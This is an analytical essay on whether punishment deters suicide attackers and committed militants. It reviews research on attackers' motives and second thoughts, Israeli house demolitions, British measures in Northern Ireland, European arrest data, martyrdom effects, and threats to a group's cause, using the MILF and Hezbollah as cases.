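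To study this motive, they searched news reports and other public sources for information on 781 attackers outside Iraq and Afghanistan, and found enough on 219. Of these, 149 showed some sign of the motive (91 of gain, 37 of loss and 21 of both). The odds of having suffered a loss were about three and a half times as high for women as for men. Attackers with more signs of the motive also killed more people (a correlation of 0.47 after allowing for education), and the signs of gain accounted for this relationship.

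These results do not distinguish the desire for significance from rival motives. The researchers counted the wish to become a religious martyr, or to fight in a holy war, as a sign of gain. It appeared in 94 cases, more than all the other kinds of sign combined. A man who died for God or for his neighbours therefore received the same code as one who wanted fame. The sample also included no terrorists other than suicide attackers for comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that journalists may overemphasise attackers' personal lives.

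The idea is still useful for thinking about threats because it draws attention to penalties the state does not control. In Webber and colleagues' account, Japanese kamikaze pilots had little wish to die and expected no reward in the afterlife. They volunteered because refusing would have disgraced them and their families. Punishment did influence these men, but the punishment they feared was dishonour, which they could avoid by dying.

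### Reward and punishment after death

Religious explanations of suicide attacks usually focus on paradise. Karimi (2023), in *The Punishment of the Grave*, argues that researchers have neglected the fear of punishment between death and resurrection. Many Muslims believe that the earth presses on a sinner's body until the ribs collapse, that even minor sins can bring this on, and that martyrs are exempt.

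Karimi collects statements from jihadists who had punishment in the grave in mind. Daniel Patrick Boyd, who led a cell in North Carolina, told his followers in a secretly recorded sermon that escaping this punishment was reason enough to fight and hope for martyrdom, even for someone who never saw paradise. A British fighter in Syria said he had liked the idea of "no accountability in the grave". A friend of Raed Jaser, a suspect in a 2013 plot to derail a Canadian train, recalled that Jaser feared the punishment and wanted to know how long it would last.

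People like these take threats seriously. They believe in a penalty worse than any a court can impose, and they think a violent death will cancel it. They therefore see execution as an escape from that penalty, which is another way for S to become negative.

No one knows how many attackers think this way. Karimi admits that the data are limited, and the fear is too common to explain much by itself. In one psychological study, most Muslim participants feared the punishment of the grave more than getting cancer. An ethnographer in Egypt found that the same fear kept devout people from immoral conduct. Only two of the Palestinian organisers considered paradise and the love of martyrdom the main cause of suicide attacks, and one from Hamas said that no religious reason is enough by itself to make a man carry one out.

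Islamic tradition also offers ways other than martyrdom to escape punishment after death. Karimi lists traditions that spare people who recite a certain chapter of the Qur'an every night, or who die by drowning or in a fire. Rinehart (2021), in *Escaping Atonement in Sunni Islam*, describes the ordinary way, which is to repent through a series of steps called *tawba*, and suggests that recruiters use the promise of martyrdom on people with a guilty conscience. Jihadist literature stresses martyrdom. A respected cleric who persuaded a frightened man that repentance was enough could remove his reason to attack, which the threat of a longer prison sentence could not do.

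### Are they simply suicidal?

In *The Myth of Martyrdom* (2013), the criminologist Adam Lankford argued that researchers had gone too far in describing suicide attackers as psychologically normal people who sacrifice themselves for a cause. He thought they resembled people who commit ordinary suicide or murder-suicide, with the same mental health problems, personal crises and hidden wishes to die. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a summary of the book in 2014, with critical replies from other researchers.

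Some of the most direct evidence comes from psychological tests that Merari gave to the 15 would-be bombers and to 12 prisoners who had committed other terrorist offences. The two groups were similar in age, education and time spent in jail. Six of the would-be bombers (40%) showed suicidal tendencies, and none of the other prisoners did. If such tendencies were equally common in both groups, all six cases would fall among the would-be bombers less than 2% of the time. Eight would-be bombers and one of the other prisoners had symptoms of depression. Merari diagnosed nine would-be bombers and two of the others with an avoidant-dependent personality, meaning that they feared humiliation and tended to let other people decide for them.

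So Lankford is probably right about a minority of attackers. Merari and colleagues describe one volunteer who made no effort to find a crowd but walked into a house on the edge of a small Israeli village and blew himself up, killing a 65-year-old woman. They infer that he mainly wanted to die. But nine of the 15 men tested showed no suicidal tendencies, and in most of the other six the tendencies were too mild to count as a clinical problem.

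McCauley and Moskalenko also doubt the diagnoses. They point out that a personality trait is a disorder only if it causes distress or interferes with daily life, and nobody had shown that these men's traits did. They also find it hard to reconcile such passive personalities with the organisers' report that about half the bombers had come forward on their own. All the men tested were Palestinian, and because all had survived, they may have been more hesitant or less capable than the bombers who died.

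### Second thoughts

Two-thirds of the would-be bombers said they had hesitated after volunteering or agreeing. Court records suggest that others hesitated too, not only the men who survived to be interviewed. Merari and colleagues examined the indictments of the organisers in their study and found that 36% of the 61 bombers these organisers had prepared abandoned the mission. McCauley and Moskalenko give the drop-out rate as 16% for volunteers and 56% for those the organisation had approached.

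Fear was usually worst on the way to the target. A man called Rafik had volunteered and threatened to join another group if his own did not send him soon. Halfway to the target, his "nerves grew weaker", he thought of his family and friends, and he turned back. His partner, Ali, had felt brave that morning but began to hesitate when he put on the explosive belt.

Delays gave such doubts time to grow. An army curfew forced a man called Jamal and his partner to wait in a village mosque. They had barely spoken before, but when they began to talk, they found that both were frightened and worried about their families. They telephoned the organiser to call off the attack. Another man, Ramzi, changed his mind at the Israeli border because he and his guide could not find a taxi.

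People who agree to die can therefore still fear death. But the fear that made these men turn back came from the mission itself, and a threat of execution would have added nothing to it.

The condition for making an attempt needs two changes to describe someone in this position. Let D be how much he dreads dying, and let W be what backing out would cost him in shame, broken promises and lost standing. He goes ahead when

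**q × B + W > D**

where q is still the chance of success. Before anyone has asked him, W is close to zero. It rises when he agrees, and again when the organisation films him reading his will, usually on the day before the attack or on the day itself. One organiser described the video as a contract, and another said that after it "there is no way back". D also rises as the moment approaches, and the outcome depends on which rises faster. Organisers mostly kept preparation down to two or three meetings, to avoid detection by Israeli intelligence. This also left recruits little time to reconsider.

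### Threats made early and threats made late

A threat of prison is most likely to work before W has risen. At that stage the recruit expects to be alive to serve the sentence if the police uncover the plot, and he loses little by refusing. The threat would also give someone like Majed an excuse. He could tell the commander that the police were watching him, which is less shameful than admitting fear. Trager and Zagorcheva also favour early threats, because success is still uncertain then.

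The effect of an early threat depends on which account fits the person. It should work best on people who agree under social pressure, since they never wanted the mission. Someone devoted to the cause will be harder to move, and half of the bombers whose families Merari interviewed had already been to jail. For a person in search of significance, a harsh and well-publicised threat may even make defying it more glamorous. A man who fears the punishment of the grave already fears a worse penalty. A suicidal recruit may welcome the danger, but he is also the one a doctor or relative might help if they noticed his condition in time.

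A threat of prison can do harm at the last moment, because the man in the taxi can be imprisoned only if he turns back instead of dying. Rafik had already decided to go home when the police caught him. If a bomber knows that he will serve twenty years for turning back, the sentence increases W and gives him a reason to detonate. A promise of leniency for anyone who surrenders before detonating would reduce W, but it would also make agreeing to a mission less risky. Merari and colleagues did not study such an offer.

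Interruption did work at a late stage. A man identified as R.M. had already backed out of one attack, in which his cousin died, and had then agreed to another. His organiser told him to detonate at once if anyone stopped him, but when a security guard challenged him at the door of a Tel Aviv restaurant, he turned and ran. Merari and colleagues think he might have gone through with it if the guard had not been there, but that almost anything could have tipped the balance by then. A challenge at the door could just as easily lead suicidal attackers and the most determined ones to detonate the bomb.

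## What happened when governments punished committed attackers harder?

Because a court cannot punish a suicide bomber who has succeeded, a government may punish his family instead. Israel's army has done this on and off since 1967 by demolishing the houses of attackers' families. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) describes the aim as changing the calculations of attackers who care what happens to their relatives. The threat gives an attacker a reason not to attack besides his own dread of dying, and it applies whether or not he expects to survive.

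House demolitions are unusually useful for studying deterrence because they don't take any attacker off the streets. If attacks fall after a demolition, fear is a more likely explanation than it is after a wave of arrests, when the police may simply have locked up the people who would have attacked.

### Demolishing the family home

The power to demolish houses as a punishment dates from 1945, when Britain ruled Palestine. Israel's army demolished almost 1,400 houses in the late 1960s and almost 500 between 1988 and 1992, and gave up the practice in 1998. It resumed in October 2001 with the home of Sa'id al-Hutri, who had killed 21 people in Tel Aviv. By the end of 2005 it had demolished 628 houses as punishment, home to 4,073 people. Some were the homes of bombers, and others belonged to people whom Israel suspected or had convicted of planning or helping with attacks.

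The army also demolished houses because of their location, for example beside a road that settlers used or above the smuggling tunnels on Gaza's border with Egypt. It did not accuse the owners of anything. Benmelech and colleagues call these demolitions "precautionary" and count 1,172 of them in 2004 and 2005, all but 25 in Gaza. They compared the two kinds of demolition using the home districts of the 150 suicide attackers between October 2000 and December 2005.

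Simply comparing districts would mislead, because violent places such as Jenin and Nablus had both more attackers and more demolitions, a correlation people sometimes cite as proof that demolitions backfire. The researchers therefore used "fixed effects", which set a separate baseline for each district and for each year. This let them test whether a district with more demolitions than usual in one month produced fewer attackers than usual in the next, after allowing for how violent the year was everywhere.

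Each punitive demolition reduced the expected number of attackers from the district in the following month by about 6%. Benmelech and colleagues mostly report the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. For punitive demolitions, this increase was about two houses in a month and was associated with 11.7% fewer attackers. For precautionary demolitions, it was about eight houses and was associated with 48.7% more attackers. The effects per house were therefore about equally strong but in opposite directions. The 48.7% figure is much larger because the army demolished houses in bigger batches when it acted for precautionary reasons.

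The absolute effect of the punitive demolitions was small. An average district produced one suicide attacker about every seven months. If each demolition cut that rate by 6% for one month, the army had to demolish more than a hundred houses, with some 700 residents, to prevent one attacker. The actual number was probably lower, because most demolitions took place in the more violent districts, where there were more attackers to deter.

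### Who was deterred, and by what?

The effect also faded quickly, shrinking almost steadily towards zero when the researchers repeated the analysis with demolitions from two to six months earlier. Demolitions in neighbouring districts had no significant effect. This is odd if attackers were weighing a known penalty, because the policy applied everywhere. A man in Hebron should have learned as much about the risk to his family from a demolition in Jenin as a man in Jenin did.

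Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted and respond only to a penalty they have recently seen. They also mention Ginges and Atran's theory that humiliation can make people passive. On that theory, people who walk past the ruins every day would feel too humiliated to act, rather than decide that an attack isn't worth the punishment.

Israeli officials describe another way demolitions might prevent attacks. They cite cases in which a recruit's relatives contacted the army and helped it stop him so that they could keep their house. The threat influenced the relatives, who had never agreed to sacrifice anything. The recruit remained as committed as ever and was prevented from attacking rather than deterred. Attack counts alone cannot be used to separate these cases from those in which the recruit himself was deterred.

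The 6% fall could also have come entirely from reluctant recruits like Majed, who could refuse a mission by saying that the army would destroy his parents' house, so it doesn't show that the most committed people responded. The organisers told Merari and colleagues that harm to their families would not stop them.

### Weaknesses of the demolition study

The most serious doubt is whether attacks fell because soldiers arrested or killed members of a cell at about the time they demolished a house. Attacks would then fall until the organisation had rebuilt the cell, even if the demolition frightened nobody. To check this, Benmelech and colleagues left out cases in which the army had demolished a house in retaliation within a month of an attack. In the remaining cases, demolitions were almost unrelated to the number of Palestinians killed, and the estimated effect was only slightly smaller. They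 conclude that the effect is due to deterrence.

That check deals with killings better than with arrests. The researchers had no district-level arrest figures, so they could not test whether arrests and demolitions coincided. To demolish a house, the army had to enter a town in force and put the surrounding streets under curfew, which would also have given it a good opportunity to arrest people.

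The yearly baselines also do not remove changes that affected all districts partway through a year. Sixteen districts are rather few for this kind of analysis, so the true uncertainty may be greater than the published margins of error. The result for precautionary demolitions is weaker still, because it rests on two years with only 28 suicide attackers and is statistically significant only when the analysis leaves out Rafah, the border town where more than half of these demolitions took place.

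The study covered only suicide attacks, because nobody had recorded where other attackers came from. A recruit who used a rifle instead of an explosive belt because of a demolition would therefore count as deterred. But suicide attacks caused over 60% of Israeli deaths from terrorism in the period, so a real reduction in them would still have saved lives.

In February 2005 an Israeli army committee under Major General Udi Shani doubted that the deterrent effect of demolitions outweighed the hatred they caused. Israel stopped using demolitions as punishment, though it later resumed. The committee's view is compatible with the statistics, because a month-long drop in attacks doesn't measure resentment that builds up over years.

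Benmelech and colleagues argue that counterterrorism measures had only a limited effect on the number of suicide attacks, and that such campaigns begin and end mainly for political reasons. They do not claim that demolitions ended the second intifada.

Human rights organisations object to demolitions whether or not they work. They have argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the practice is a war crime because it punishes innocent people for what somebody else did. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying state to destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israeli officials reply that demolitions fall under this exception, and the court has repeatedly declined to interfere. The moral objection is that the threat works by hurting people because the attacker loves them. A government that accepts this objection gives up one of the few penalties it can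 still impose after the attacker dies.

### Selective and indiscriminate punishment

Researchers on civil war distinguish selective punishment, which targets people for what they have done, from indiscriminate punishment, which falls on whoever is there. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in 2006 that selective violence can suppress a rebellion and that indiscriminate violence strengthens it.

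The condition for making an attempt partly explains this, because S counts only the loss that acting adds. A family in Jenin keeps its house if its sons stay at home, but a family beside the Egyptian border loses its house whatever its sons do, so the demolition adds nothing to S. It does give the sons a grievance, which can raise B. Joining an armed group may even become the safer choice if the group offers protection.

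Curfews confine everyone in a town, and each extra day of curfew in a month was also associated with about 6% more suicide attackers from the district the following month. But the army may have imposed curfews where it expected trouble, in which case some of those attackers would have come anyway.

Benmelech and colleagues classify punitive demolitions as selective because the demolitions target known offenders. Most of the 4,073 people who lost their homes were presumably not offenders. But deterrence depends on whether a family can avoid the penalty by keeping its members out of violence, and these families usually could. A punishment can therefore be selective enough to deter and still be unjust to most of the people who suffer it.

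Evidence from other wars mostly supports Kalyvas. Benmelech and colleagues cite research that found violence rose after coalition forces killed civilians in Iraq, and similar results for American bombing in Vietnam. But they also cite Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, where insurgents attacked less after indiscriminate violence by the Russian army. Indiscriminate punishment evidently does not always backfire. It may suppress attacks by destroying what insurgents need or by terrifying the people who shelter them, even if the insurgents remain just as committed.

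### Six British interventions in Northern Ireland

Irish republicans who fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland accepted a high risk of prison or death, but most of them meant to survive their attacks. In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined whether attacks rose or fell after each of six major British measures between 1969 and 1992.

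The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which is often used in medicine to study how long patients survive. Here it estimates the risk of a new attack at each moment since the last one, and how much that risk changes after a government measure. The researchers count shorter gaps between attacks as backlash and longer gaps as deterrence.

Backlash was more common than deterrence. In a summary of the study, Dugan and LaFree write that the risk of attacks rose after three measures and fell after one, while two seemed to have no effect. The risk fell after Operation Motorman, a surge of over 30,000 troops in the summer of 1972, in which the army retook districts of Belfast and Londonderry that republicans had closed to it.

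Motorman is weak evidence for deterrence in the strict sense. A heavy troop presence makes planting a bomb more dangerous, but it also makes bombs harder to move and deprives an armed group of the streets where it stores weapons and trains recruits. The gaps between attacks would have lengthened even if every republican had been as willing to attack as before. Deterrence by punishment, deterrence by denial and prevention all lengthen the gaps, so their effects look the same in the hazard model.

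The three cases of backlash have a similar problem, because governments bring in harsh measures when they expect violence to get worse. Attacks may therefore rise after a measure without rising because of it. With six events in one conflict, it is hard to separate a measure's effect from everything else happening at the time. The study does show that a rich state with a large army repeatedly tried to suppress a committed movement by force, and that attacks usually did not become less frequent afterwards.

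### Arrests, convictions and longer sentences

Most democracies handle terrorism through the police and the courts. They can try to catch more people, convict more of those they catch or lengthen their sentences. In the condition, the first two raise p and the third raises S. *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, 2023) used data on 28 European Union states over 16 years and appeared to support Weinblatt's view that the risk of capture matters and the length of the sentence does not.

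In one study, terrorism was lower where arrests and convictions were more likely, and slightly higher where the rate of charges was higher. Longer sentences did not seem to reduce terrorism and may have increased it. The estimated effect of arrests was tiny. A 1% rise in the arrest rate went with a 0.017% fall in the terrorism rate, so a country that doubled its arrest rate could expect about 1% less terrorism the following year.

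The data do not support these findings. Fitzgerald (2024) tried to reproduce them in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values* and could not. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, published a peer-reviewed version of the critique in February 2026, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where Fitzgerald was a doctoral researcher.

The measure of terrorism was faulty. It was supposed to be a transformation of each country's attack rate that leaves zero as zero. But in the 305 cases where a country had no attacks in a year, the variable took 292 different values, all above zero. Across the dataset, it tended to be lower where there were more attacks. Using this variable could therefore make arrests appear to reduce terrorism even if they don't.

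The measures of punishment also had faults. The study defined the arrest rate as arrests divided by attacks, so the rate was undefined for the 72% of observations with no attacks. Where it was defined, it was often far above 100%. In 2018, for example, Belgium had 166 arrests for every attack, which gave it an arrest rate of 16,600%.

Sentence length is the most important variable for judging the effects of harsher punishment. Europol, the EU's police agency, gives no average sentence for most countries in most years, usually because no court had sentenced any terrorists. The dataset recorded these missing figures as sentences of zero years. Luxembourg had no terrorist attacks in the whole period, so it appeared as a country with no attacks and no prison time for terrorists. Cases like this make longer sentences seem to go with more attacks, as they would if harsh sentences caused a backlash.

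When Fitzgerald tried to repeat one of the main analyses, the estimates were at least 77.7% smaller than the published ones. Removing the invented values left only 180 of the 420 observations, and none of the four measures had a statistically significant effect after a correction for testing four at once. Arrests and sentences could still make a difference, because the corrected data include too few observations to detect a modest effect. The European evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes Weinblatt's argument.

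### Deterred or locked up?

The evidence from Israel on arrests is more consistent. Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005), whose work Benmelech and colleagues summarise, found that suicide attacks became less frequent after arrests and more frequent after targeted killings of suspects. In their model, arrests reduce the "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry out attacks, and recruitment replenishes it.

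Benmelech and colleagues found no clear effect of targeted killings in either direction, and two other economists, Jaeger and Paserman, found none either. Comparing killings with arrests is unfair because the army used them in different circumstances. It preferred to arrest suspects where it controlled the ground, and killed them from a distance in particularly violent periods when it did not. Attacks might well have been more common after killings than after arrests even if both methods worked equally well.

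*Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?*, a newer study, reports similar results from 177 months of Israeli data from 2009 to 2023. It uses a statistical model that predicts each month's terrorism from terrorism and government responses in recent months. More incarceration and more injuries to offenders were each associated with less terrorism. "Neutralization", the usual Israeli term for killing or disabling an attacker, had no significant effect.

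That study's title conflates deterrence with the removal of offenders. If the police imprison a hundred would-be attackers, attacks would be expected to fall even if nobody were deterred. Kaplan's result could also occur without deterrence, and the idea of a terror stock assumes that arrests work largely by removing people. Monthly national totals cannot separate the two effects.

A change in the law could separate deterrence from prevention. If a parliament raises the sentence for an offence from 10 years to 20, everyone in prison for that offence during the first 10 years would have been there under the old law too. If the offence becomes less common during that time and nothing else has changed, the longer sentence must have deterred people. None of the terrorism studies described here uses such a change, so the evidence that arrests work is mainly evidence for prevention.

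Hasisi, Weisburd and colleagues (2020) studied people released after serving sentences for terrorism offences in Israel. Those with longer sentences were less likely to commit another terrorism offence, even though prison was no longer physically stopping them. But deterrence may not be the reason, because people who serve longer sentences are also older when they come out, their organisation may no longer exist, and the security services may watch them more closely. The study also covers only people who have already been in prison, so it does not show whether long sentences deter people who have yet to offend.

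Imprisonment can also produce attackers. *Imprisonment and Terrorism* (2020) describes how prisons can strengthen the commitment of existing members and let them make contacts and exchange ideas. It cites a prisoner on temporary release who killed two police officers and a civilian in Liège in 2018, within hours of leaving. His case also shows that imprisonment physically prevents people from attacking only while they are in prison, whereas someone who has been deterred should still hold back after release.

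The balance of these effects may depend on the country. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* found that arrests affected the later risk of extremist violence differently in Canada and Sweden. Both are stable democracies with similar criminal justice systems, so if results from one do not carry over to the other, it would be rash to apply a figure from Nablus in 2002 to either.

### How punishment makes martyrs

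The studies above count attacks, so they combine everything that a punishment does. Suppose that it takes one attacker out of action, frightens *d* others into giving up and moves *r* others to join. The number of active attackers then changes by

**r − d − 1**

Punishment that removes one attacker backfires when it recruits more people (*r*) than it deters (*d*) plus the one it removes, or *r* > *d* + 1. Killings and arrests both remove one person, so if Kaplan and colleagues are right that attacks rise after killings and fall after arrests, the likely reason is that killings bring in more recruits. Punishing a dead suicide bomber's family removes nobody, so it backfires if it recruits more people than it deters.

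Moskalenko and McCauley (2012) point out in *The Political Power of Martyrdom*, a review of three books on the subject, that someone who dies for a cause becomes a martyr only if other people see the death as a sacrifice. People may instead see it as a mistake, a symptom of mental illness, an escape from personal troubles or a bid for status. The review cites Jon and Benjamin Cole's example of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, which puts up posters of its dead, renames streets after them and broadcasts videos about them.

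The Coles also say that such a death makes the martyr's beliefs impossible to ignore for those who share the cause, and shames people who realise that someone has died on their behalf while they have done nothing. In the previous section's notation, it raises W, the loss from backing out, even for people who have not yet volunteered. A state that kills a popular figure may therefore make his neighbours more embarrassed about not volunteering.

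The government can partly influence how people interpret a death. A man whom soldiers shoot in front of a crowd looks like a victim, while one who serves an ordinary sentence after a fair trial is harder for his supporters to portray as one. It may also matter whom the state kills. Benmelech and colleagues cite a study of Israeli stock prices, which suggested that investors expected more violence after Israel assassinated a Palestinian political leader and less after it assassinated a military one. Investors' expectations are only indirect evidence of what recruits would do, but the investors had money at stake in getting them right. A military commander's death deprives his organisation of skills that are hard to replace, while a political leader is better known and probably makes a more effective martyr.

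Anger may not last, however. Another study that Benmelech and colleagues cite found that during the second intifada, Palestinian opinion became more radical within a month of Israeli forces killing Palestinians, but the change faded within three months. The deterrent effect of demolitions faded over a similar period. If fear and anger both fade this quickly, a government that relies on punishment has to keep punishing people to maintain the fear, which also renews the anger.

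The argument about martyrs is weakest on how opinion leads to action. Moskalenko and McCauley say researchers know a fair amount about how individuals come to sacrifice themselves, less about how a community comes to honour them, and least about how that honour leads other people to do more for the cause. In the case the Coles studied, for example, most British Muslims rejected terrorism and did not celebrate the bombers who came from among them, but small radical networks kept the bombers' memory alive, and that may have been enough to inspire others.

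Moskalenko and McCauley cite polls in which about 70% of British Muslims thought the war on terrorism was a war on Islam, and about 15% thought suicide attacks on civilians in defence of Islam were often or sometimes justified. They end by asking what would happen if a campaign of persuasion cut those figures to 14% and 3%, and British Muslims knew it. Attacks might fall, because a martyr would have fewer admirers. But the few who still believed might feel that the cause was now desperate and depended on them alone. Moskalenko and McCauley say existing research is not enough to predict which would happen.

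## Can a threat or an offer to the cause work where a threat to the person fails?

Prison, death and the demolition of a family home harm attackers or people close to them. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a state can instead threaten what a committed actor values most, the cause itself. Someone who would die for an independent homeland may still hold back if an attack would make independence less likely.

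### Motivation and compatible aims

Trager and Zagorcheva sort terrorist groups by their motivation and by whether the state could grant at least part of what they want. Motivation here means how far members value their political goals above life, liberty, property and social standing. Both characteristics are matters of degree, but dividing each in two gives four cases.

| | State could accept some of the group's aims | Aims of state and group are exactly opposed |
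|---|---|---|
| Lower motivation | Threaten life, liberty or property | Threaten life, liberty or property |
| High motivation | Threaten the group's political aims | "Temporary deterrence" at most |

Denial can help in all four cases, because it makes attacks less rewarding for everyone. Threats to life and liberty work on less motivated people, whatever their politics, because they would rather stay home and the state will usually leave them alone if they do.

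A highly motivated group whose aims are exactly opposed to the state's may pause its attacks, but only to prepare a bigger one. Trager and Zagorcheva call this temporary deterrence. It gives the state time to pursue the group, but can also make the state complacent. They think few groups fit this description and that, for the United States in 2005, only parts of al-Qaeda did. Most of the 42 organisations on the American list of foreign terrorist groups cared mainly about a local conflict in which the United States had little at stake. The United States could therefore threaten to help a group's local enemy, and offer to stay out if the group left American interests alone.

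A state can also damage a group's cause without finding any of its members. It can give money and weapons to the government the group is fighting, support a rival movement, or restrict the group's travel and fund-raising. Being hard to find therefore protects a group's members better than it protects their goals.

### Putting the cause at risk

To include this kind of threat in the condition for making an attempt, let F be the loss to the cause if the attempt fails, compared with what would have happened without an attempt. If only failure brings punishment, the actor tries when

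**q × B > (1 − q) × (p × S + F)**

and the success threshold is (pS + F)/(B + pS + F).

The actor in the earlier example values success at 1,000 years of life and faces certain punishment worth 50 years if the attempt fails. If failure would also set the cause back by an amount the actor would give 500 years to prevent, the minimum chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile to the actor rises from about 4.8% to 550/1,550, or about 35%. These numbers are only illustrative.

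Unlike S, F grows with commitment. Someone who cares ten times as much about the cause values its success ten times as much and minds a setback ten times as much. The table is based on the assumption that a failed attempt sets the cause back half as far as success would advance it.

| Value of success (B) | Loss to the cause (F) | Threshold with punishment alone | Threshold with both |
|---|---|---|---|
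| 100 | 50 | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4.8% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 34% |

Punishment has almost no effect on the most committed actor in the table, but the threat to the cause still deters that actor from any plan with less than about a one-in-three chance of success. Trager and Zagorcheva likewise write that highly motivated terrorists are reluctant to run even fairly small risks with their political goals.

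A threat to the cause does not deter if the cause has nothing to lose. A movement without territory, money or legal standing may be no worse off after a failed attack than before it, in which case F is close to zero. Actors also discount a threat they doubt. If the actor in the example sees only a one-in-five chance that the state will carry it out, F counts for 100 instead of 500, and the threshold falls to 13%.

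### Why a threat needs an offer

F, like S, includes only what the actor could save by holding back. If the government intends to crush the movement anyway, its members gain nothing by restraint. Let g be the chance that the cause suffers the same loss even if the actor does nothing, and assume that a successful attempt would prevent it. The actor now tries when

**q × B + g × F > (1 − q) × (p × S + F)**

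If the actor fully trusts the state, g is zero and the threshold is 35%, as before. If g is one half, the threshold falls to 19%. If the actor is sure that the state will destroy the cause's gains even without an attack, the threshold falls to 3.2%. This is lower than the 4.8% that applies when nobody threatens the cause, because an attack might now save gains that would otherwise certainly be lost.

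Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, points out that the United States had vowed to crush al-Qaeda, so the group's leaders had little reason to think that anyone would stop hunting them if they gave up terrorism.

A believable offer requires an outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. When their preferences are exactly opposed, no such outcome exists, because any settlement the group prefers to war is worse for the state than war. The state would not propose such a settlement, and the group would be foolish to trust the state if it did. In that situation, as the strategist Thomas Schelling put it, "we would just proceed to hurt and frustrate each other" (quoted by Trager and Zagorcheva).

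The state must also be able to take back what it offers. Trager and Zagorcheva advise against relying on the release of captured militants, which strengthens a group and leaves the state no leverage over it afterwards. A state can, however, suspend aid or intervene in a local war if the group breaks the bargain.

### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Trager and Zagorcheva's main test case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim rebel army in the southern Philippines. The MILF kept pursuing self-rule after the Philippine army overran its main base, Camp Abubakar, in 2000, which Trager and Zagorcheva take as a sign of high motivation. Intelligence sources said the MILF had opened the camp to foreign jihadists at Osama bin Laden's request. The group also had links with Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in South-East Asia.

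After September 2001 the United States threatened to list the MILF as a terrorist organisation, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's area would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its ties with Jemaah Islamiah. Meanwhile, the Philippine government was negotiating with the MILF and seemed willing to grant many of its demands. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence about Abu Sayyaf, a smaller armed group known for kidnapping.

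The case is a useful test because the MILF had worked with these networks before, so it presumably had some wish to do so, and because American pressure increased for reasons that had little to do with the MILF. But the evidence is ambiguous. Peace talks had begun before the attacks of September 2001, and the MILF condemned those attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for a jihad against the United States. In October 2003, almost a year after the MILF's promise, Washington was still demanding that the group end its links with Jemaah Islamiah.

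Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this approach with a joint American and Philippine military operation against Abu Sayyaf in 2002. The operation killed several hundred members, but most of the leaders survived and the group moved to another island. Abu Sayyaf seemed to be mainly interested in ransom money, which weakens the comparison. By Trager and Zagorcheva's own argument, such a group should be easier than the MILF to deter with threats to life and liberty.

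Helping foreign jihadists, which the MILF gave up, was never its main aim, and the benefit of helping them was small compared with what the group stood to lose at home. The case therefore supports the claim that a committed group will sacrifice a minor aim to protect a major one, but it does not show that a threat can make such a group abandon the aim it cares about most.

### The Philippine bargain since 2014

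The MILF stopped fighting for its main aim only after a large concession. In a 2014 peace deal, the rebels agreed to disarm in return for a larger, better funded and more powerful autonomous region than the existing one, according to ABC News' *Former Muslim rebels lead results in first election* (2026). The MILF led the region's appointed interim government from 2019. Governing gave it much more to lose by returning to war, so the settlement should have increased F.

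It also gave the MILF more reason to worry that the national government would not keep its promises. In March 2025 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. replaced the region's chief minister, the MILF chairman Murad Ebrahim, with the group's former military chief, Abdulraof Macacua. In July the MILF suspended the disarmament of its remaining 14,000 fighters until the government complied with more of the agreement, as Manila Bulletin's *Peace monitor warns Bangsamoro process at perilous juncture amid eroding trust* (2025) reported. The armed fighters help deter the government from breaking the agreement, but they also give it a reason to doubt that the MILF will keep its own promises.

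CoverStory's *Trouble down south* (2026) quotes the MILF's official publication as saying that by February 2026 the agreement was, in practice, "in a state of suspension". The region still held its first parliamentary election that September, after four postponements. Engelbrecht considers this an achievement in itself in *An historic poll puts peace to the test in the Philippines* (2026). Rival parties led by Macacua and Murad won 31 and 30 of the 80 seats, and on 30 October parliament elected Macacua chief minister by 51 votes to 27 (Asian Journal, *Macacua elected Bangsamoro chief minister as first regular Parliament takes office*, 2026).

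The two sides have not finished carrying out the deal. A political scientist warned that the process could still reverse unless the leaders sign a final exit agreement and complete the disarmament before June 2028 (Murcia, 2026, *Expert*). Marcos met MILF leaders in November to discuss how to sustain the peace (Guay, 2026, *Marcos meets MILF leaders to advance peace process in BARMM*).

The army captured the MILF's base but could not make its leaders give up. A dozen years after the deal, they are competing for votes. How much of this is deterrence is unclear. The MILF may be refraining from violence because it fears losing its autonomy, or because it now has much of what it was fighting for.

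### Hezbollah and the agreement of 1996

Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state that cannot stop a group's violence can sometimes persuade the group to limit it. In the early 1990s Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah each attacked civilians in retaliation for attacks on their own forces. In 1996 Israel bombarded Lebanon in an operation that an Israeli general said should "break Hezbollah". About 400,000 Lebanese fled north, and 102 civilians sheltering in a United Nations compound died.

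Rockets continued to hit northern Israel throughout the operation. The United States then brokered an agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese ally promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah remained free to fight Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva judged in 2005 that the agreement had generally kept the conflict within these limits.

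In their explanation, Hezbollah feared losing the ability to fight for its cause. The bombardment had put pressure on the Lebanese government and risked turning the population against the movement. But Hezbollah also won protection for Lebanese civilians, and it gave up attacks on Israeli towns without giving up its main campaign. As with the MILF, the bargain did not require the group to give up its most important aim. Israel had also made its threat credible by killing civilians and driving people from their homes, so even a successful threat to a cause can be hard to defend morally.

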